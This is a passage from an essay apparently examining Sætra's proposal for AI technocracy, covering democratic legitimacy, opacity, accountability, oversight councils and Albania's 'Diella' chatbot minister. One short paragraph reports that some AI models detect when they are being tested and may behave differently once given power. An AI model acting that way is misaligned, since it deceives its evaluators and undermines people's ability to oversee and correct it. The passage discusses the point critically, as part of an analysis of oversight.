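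One food charity is weak evidence for that, since the people involved knew the work and agreed on its purpose. The example also fits Sætra's scheme badly. Participants judged how much extra travel was worth accepting to reach a needier recipient, a kind of trade-off he would mostly hand to AI while people debated fundamental values. WeBuildAI is better evidence that ordinary people can help make policy. Participants also didn't have to persuade or listen to one another, because their models did the voting.

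### Sætra's later case for democracy

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022), Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh criticised the example Sætra had relied on earlier. They object that WeBuildAI collects and adds up preferences, and that research on AI tax policy, including later work on the AI Economist, uses "democratizing" to mean little more than open-source code. They argue that letting people take part in coding would be "a hollow form of democratization" unless it were connected to something like public deliberation.

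Sætra and colleagues mainly argue that democracy involves more than finding the policy most people prefer. People may change their minds in deliberation, so a system that takes their preferences as fixed leaves out part of the process. Organised groups also speak for different sections of the public, and some conflicts may never be resolved. In 2020 Sætra had taken from Schumpeter the idea that politics is about finding the best policies. Here he and his colleagues use Schumpeter against the technocratic view, citing his emphasis on competitive elections and political leadership, which an algorithm that searches for popular policies ignores.

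Sætra observed in 2020 that technocracy tends to flourish in crises, when the need for efficient policy is most obvious. In *Climate change and the political pathways of AI* (2023), Coeckelbergh and Sætra examine the choice between technocracy and democracy in the case of climate change, where technocracy might look most tempting. They treat the choice as a dilemma, set out two political pathways for AI and question the assumptions behind both.

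By then Sætra was also giving reasons to value democracy. In *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, an essay for the political science blog The Loop, he writes that democracy "will certainly face challenges" from AI if its only value lies in distributing goods and making decisions effectively. He thinks democracy is also valuable because citizens meet, are puzzled by one another and become curious. He argues that AI should help citizens deliberate but should not do it for them.

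He developed the point in a book published in Norwegian, *How to Save Democracy from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and in a Pondering AI interview about it, *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*. He accepts that democratic processes are slow and often have flawed results, but says that citizens learn through them what other people want and how to deal with one another, and work out their society's goals. One of his examples is Google DeepMind's "Habermas machine", an AI mediator that drafts statements a group can agree on. People supported its statements more than those written by human mediators. Sætra objects that people could reach agreement this way without ever talking to each other or finding out what the others had wanted.

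AI can perhaps help people understand one another without replacing their judgement. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and a visual display shows them alongside predicted support for the policy. In an experiment with 181 people, all of whom faced decisions they disagreed with, using the display increased perceived legitimacy, trust and understanding of other people's views. Sætra might still object that the participants encountered one another only on a screen.

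Sætra's later view does not strictly contradict the 2020 article, which left open the question of democracy's value. In the Pondering AI interview he still says that every society has some technocracy, and warns only against going "all out". He has also begun to answer his own challenge to show why democracy is good.

Part of his answer still depends on democracy's results, here learning and mutual understanding rather than the quality of policies. Whether democracy produces these effects is an empirical question. His observation from 2020 that few people take part is a problem for this argument, because people who stay away from politics can learn little from it. He thinks that local politics teaches people most, and an AI that set only national tax rates would leave local politics alone. The argument from learning is therefore much stronger against an AI that runs everything than against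 one with a few limited tasks.

In the Pondering AI interview, Sætra says that the democratic process "continually" re-establishes a society's goals. This is a more serious problem for his 2020 argument, in which a society first settles its values and AI then finds policies to match. If people form their goals partly by arguing about policies, leaving policy to AI would remove one of the ways they decide what to ask of it.

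## Morality, transparency and accountability

Even if citizens voted to let an AI make policy, they could still object that it has no conscience, that nobody can follow its reasoning, and that it is unclear who answers for its mistakes. These are the last three objections Sætra considers.

### Machines and moral decisions

One objection is that computers should not make decisions that affect people's lives and wellbeing, because such decisions call for compassion and wisdom, which only humans have. Sætra replies that, taken literally, this would rule out self-driving cars, brake assistance, loan software and programs that detect financial fraud. He calls these implications "absurd" and concludes that the real issue is who is accountable for what a machine does.

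Sætra's reply works against the objection as he words it, but a critic could easily narrow the objection to machines making binding public decisions, which the state will force people to obey. This would allow brake assistance, which doesn't order anyone to do anything. It would also allow a bank's software, which can ruin a person's plans but leaves the applicant free to try another bank, while people can't choose a different tax law. Of Sætra's examples, the narrower ban would mainly affect bail, and many people who are happy with brake assistance think a judge should decide who gets bail. The ban would therefore avoid the absurd consequences and still exclude an AI technocracy.

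The narrower ban also has an awkward case, because it would cover the speed limits on some motorways that change automatically with the traffic and that drivers must obey. Few people mind these limits, presumably because officials decided what the system may do and can turn it off. A sensible ban would therefore let machines issue binding decisions within rules made by accountable people. That exception would not cover a national tax policy, since rules loose enough to let an AI design one would leave most of the policy undecided. The exception does depend on accountability, which Sætra thought was the central issue, but his conclusion is better than the argument he gives for it.

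Sætra also suggests that a machine that can't be moral can't be immoral either. If power corrupts, an AI that can't be corrupted might be an improvement on today's politicians. But the people who choose its data and goals can still be corrupt, and a minister who wanted to help a friend might do it more discreetly by adjusting a model than by changing a law. Sætra adds that nobody tests politicians for morality, so it is unclear why AI should have to pass such a test. Voters do judge politicians' characters, though not very well, and politicians know that they can lose office or go to prison, whereas no comparable threat can deter an AI.

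### Judging the machine by its results

The fourth objection is that AI is not transparent, so people cannot fully control it. Sætra replies first that people can judge an AI by its results. Politicians already rely on economists whose reasoning they can't follow, and they care more about what a new tax system will do than about how the economists arrived at it. If people could work out the answers themselves, they would not need the AI. His second reply is that AI is transparent, because people know its methods and data even if they find it hard to understand how these lead to a decision. He writes that a decision is transparent by definition "if nothing is hidden or secret".

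The second reply cannot apply to the magical decision box, because nobody knows how the box makes decisions. Sætra calls it "by definition unfathomable". He therefore has to either give up the claim that AI is transparent or accept that the box is a poor model of AI.

Even for real AI, Sætra's definition of transparency is too weak, because it deals only with secrecy. Danaher distinguishes worries about secrecy, such as the covert collection of personal data, from the worry about opacity, which is that people can't follow a system's reasoning. A company could publish all the billions of numbers that make up a neural network without helping a taxpayer understand why the top tax rate had gone up.

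Danaher's argument from opacity has two premises:

1. Legitimate procedures for making public decisions must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. The more public bodies rely on algorithmic systems, the less scope people have to do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise rests on a mixed view of legitimacy, in which both results and procedures count. Danaher points out that someone who cared only about results might accept cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. He also thinks that a state fails to treat citizens as moral equals if it coerces them in ways they cannot examine. If it uses an algorithm to find likely tax evaders, people need to be able to scrutinise the factors the algorithm uses, not just be told what it does, though they don't need to scrutinise every detail of how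 it works.

Danaher gives several reasons for the second premise. Companies protect their algorithms as trade secrets, and governments keep theirs secret so that people can't game them. Machine learning systems form their own rules, which their programmers often cannot explain. Each algorithm also interacts with many others, so understanding one may not reveal much. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts goods wherever there is space. The workers know the purpose of the system, but they can't find anything without it. He fears that public administration could gradually become dependent on algorithms in the same way, with a good reason for adopting each new system.

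Danaher calls this a threat but does not conclude that governments should get rid of their algorithms. Better tax collection pays for public services, and a carefully built system might be less biased than the officials it replaced. The benefits of AI rule might therefore outweigh the threat he identifies.

One answer is that human government is opaque too, since few people understand how a finance ministry reaches its decisions. Danaher replies that this dependence on experts may be a compromise between good results and good procedures, but that people should probably overcome it if they can. He adds that data-mining could widen the gap between experts and everyone else. Sætra responds that an AI technocracy might be better than what exists now, though he does not claim it would be ideal. He would consider it desirable if it made government more efficient and left other aspects of political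 life as they were.

That is a fair response to anyone who compares AI with a perfect democracy. But Sætra's own account suggests that other aspects of political life would change. He writes that politicians would not control an AI the way they now control their bureaucrats, and that the risks in a computer's decisions are harder to identify than those of fallible human leaders. A minister who doesn't understand an economist's model can ask about its assumptions, consult another economist, or find a new adviser. Other economists can follow the economist's reasoning even if most people can't, but nobody can follow the reasoning of a black-box AI.

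Judging an AI by its results also requires reliable evidence of how it will behave. Some current AI models can detect when people are testing them, and a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently once it has power. A government could keep checking the AI's decisions after that, but those decisions would already be affecting people.

### Reasons that citizens can use

Good results can also hide unfair treatment. The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that a just society must treat people as equals in a way that they can see. Suppose that an AI meets its target for reducing benefit fraud by investigating mostly immigrants. The published totals look excellent, but a claimant who loses a benefit cannot tell whether the system had proper grounds. Human officials discriminate too, but a claimant can demand to know which legal condition the claim failed to meet and can dispute the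 answer. A machine learning system may reject a claim only because it resembles earlier ones that turned out to be fraudulent, and that resemblance does not connect the law with the facts of the claimant's case.

This problem mostly concerns AI that applies rules to individuals. Sætra's AI would make the rules, and a rule can be clear even if nobody knows how the AI arrived at it. Anyone can read a tax schedule, work out what they owe and complain that it is unfair to large families. Citizens are therefore better off with an opaque lawmaker than with an opaque official, although they still don't know why the AI chose this schedule over the others.

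In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) argues that a public needs to know this before it can authorise a law. Slater imagines an AI very similar to the magical decision box, though without discussing Sætra, and names it Landru after a computer in *Star Trek*. Landru designs better policies than politicians do and keeps up with changes in public opinion, so politicians start to adopt its proposals routinely. When one of them ignores its advice and things go badly, outraged citizens hold a referendum and let Landru make all policy from then on.

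Slater objects that Landru's laws would no longer be the citizens' own, even if the citizens would have chosen the same ones. An employer can rightly feel wronged if an assistant orders new furniture without asking, even if the employer would have ordered it anyway. Slater adopts the philosopher Ben Colburn's view of autonomy, on which people govern themselves only if they are responsible for the shape of their lives, and they can't be responsible for decisions they know nothing about. One referendum would therefore not be enough, and citizens would need a regular say and access to the reasons for preferring Landru's policies to the alternatives. Slater concludes that the public could not authorise the laws of a black box, but could authorise laws with an explanation that some people understood and could pass on to others.

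The conclusion is slightly too strong. Voters mainly need to know what a policy would do and what the alternatives are. Independent economists could tell them that about a tax schedule without knowing how the AI had found it, much as patients consent to operations based on scans they couldn't explain. But this works only while the policies are simple enough for economists to assess. Sætra wants AI for problems beyond human reasoning, and people become less able to check its proposals for themselves as its advantage over them grows.

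Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies and doubts that opacity is the fundamental problem. In Volkov's view, opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to further wrongs, in which rulers fail to respect the public's rights and meet their obligations to it. Algorithms do not seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards people apply to human rulers have less force against them. Critics of algocracy would need new grounds for calling it illegitimate.

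If Volkov is right, the fourth objection is weaker than it looks. But people put algorithms in power, and those people keep their duty to explain decisions to citizens. A government that must give its citizens reasons for a tax must still do so when a machine makes the decision, even though the machine has no such duty. Opacity matters because it prevents the people who installed the machine from giving those reasons.

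### Who answers for the AI?

The fifth objection is that responsibility for political decisions must be clear, and AI makes it less clear. A minister answers for a ministry's mistakes, but Sætra accepts that this arrangement would fail if ministers no longer controlled what their technocrats did. The AI can't be held responsible either unless the law treats it as a person. He suggests that the law could hold the AI's producers responsible, or that a human council for machine control could supervise the AI and answer for it.

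Liability suits a product with a recognisable defect. If a bug sends the wrong tax bill to a million people, the producer can pay for the damage. Most complaints about policy don't involve a defect of this kind. Nearly every tax change makes somebody worse off, and a producer who had to compensate everyone who lost out would never sell an AI to a government. If the producer pays only for errors, someone has to show that the AI should have chosen another policy, which is hard when nobody can follow its reasoning. Compensation is also a poor substitute for political responsibility, because voters cannot remove a company as they can a government.

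The council looks more promising. Sætra would have it set the AI's direction and goal and make sure that the AI does what people want. In his conclusion, he calls it a "democratic council of values and AI control". But because the same members would choose the goals and judge whether the AI had met them, they would have an interest in reporting success. It would be safer to give these two tasks to separate bodies.

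Danaher doubts that human review can solve the problem. People can't review a system they can't interpret, and if a system can be interpreted, only experts will manage it, so citizens and courts will have to trust the experts' findings. Rule by algorithm would then become rule by experts. Sætra admits that few people can exercise this kind of control, and he wants to educate the population as well as set up the council. Education would help the public ask better questions, but it can't make anyone understand a system that even experts can't interpret.

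The council might use a second AI to examine the first. Danaher discusses a similar idea, giving citizens their own AI assistants, but objects that citizens would then depend on whoever built the assistants. He also cites computer chess, where teams of humans and computers played the best games at the time. The strongest human players were not always the best teammates for a computer, because they overruled it too often.

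A council would face the same difficulty. If the AI makes better policy than people, the council will usually make things worse by overruling it, so members who believe this will hardly ever step in. If members doubt it and overrule the AI often, they will lose much of the benefit that justified using it.

People can still usefully supervise an AI in some ways without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that patients who take them do better than similar patients who don't. A council could try an AI's new bus routes in a few towns and compare them with towns that kept the old ones. A government could also forbid certain outcomes, such as a tax rate above a fixed limit. But it could not easily run a controlled trial of a national tax system, and in a pandemic many people might die before a trial produced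 results. Such supervision works best where mistakes show up quickly and people can reverse them, which excludes several of the large problems Sætra has in mind.

This also limits what the council can fairly answer for. Sætra says politicians could not be responsible for an AI they did not control, and by the same reasoning the council would not be to blame for individual policies. Its members could reasonably answer for approving the AI, for the limits they set and for ignoring warning signs.

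Sætra also requires backup systems, because a state can act on a warning only if it has something else to turn to. If an AI has designed a country's taxes for twenty years, the country needs officials with enough practice to take over, not just an off switch. Keeping them would look wasteful while the AI did well, and a government short of money would be tempted to let them go. The backup would have to exist before the AI took over. Danaher warns that once opaque systems dominate a field, it may be very difficult to insist on ones that humans can review.

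### The power of the producers

Sætra admits that putting AI in power also puts its makers in power, "in a certain sense". He requires supervision partly for this reason, but the makers' power would also make supervision harder.

The company that built the AI would know far more about it than the council, which would probably depend on the company's engineers to explain it. An update could change a country's policies without a vote. A country with no working alternative would also have little bargaining power when the contract came up for renewal. The council would therefore need authority over the company as well as the AI, including the right to inspect the system, approve each update and move the work to another supplier.

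Albania's AI "minister", Diella, which the government announced in September 2025, is a small example of how much an AI system's makers matter. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that Albania's national information-society agency first created Diella as a chatbot, with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and that it later received ministerial rank. Its declared purpose was to fight corruption. A year after the announcement, Prime Minister Edi Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that his government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

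By then the agency that had built Diella was under suspicion. The Albanian news report *OCCRP* (24 Orë) cites the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project as saying that investigators are looking into the agency over rigged tenders and collaboration with a criminal group. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money. These are allegations, and an investigation of the agency does not show that its chatbot made any corrupt decisions.

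Diella falls far short of the superior policymaker Sætra imagines, but it shows why an incorruptible machine would not guarantee an honest government. Although a chatbot can't take bribes, a ministerial title doesn't make it accountable, because it can't resign, stand trial or lose an election. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. In Albania, any answer has to include the agency that built Diella and the government that promoted it. Producer liability would achieve little there because the producer is part of the state, so taxpayers would pay the compensation. A council for machine control would be more useful, provided that neither the agency nor the prime minister chose its members.
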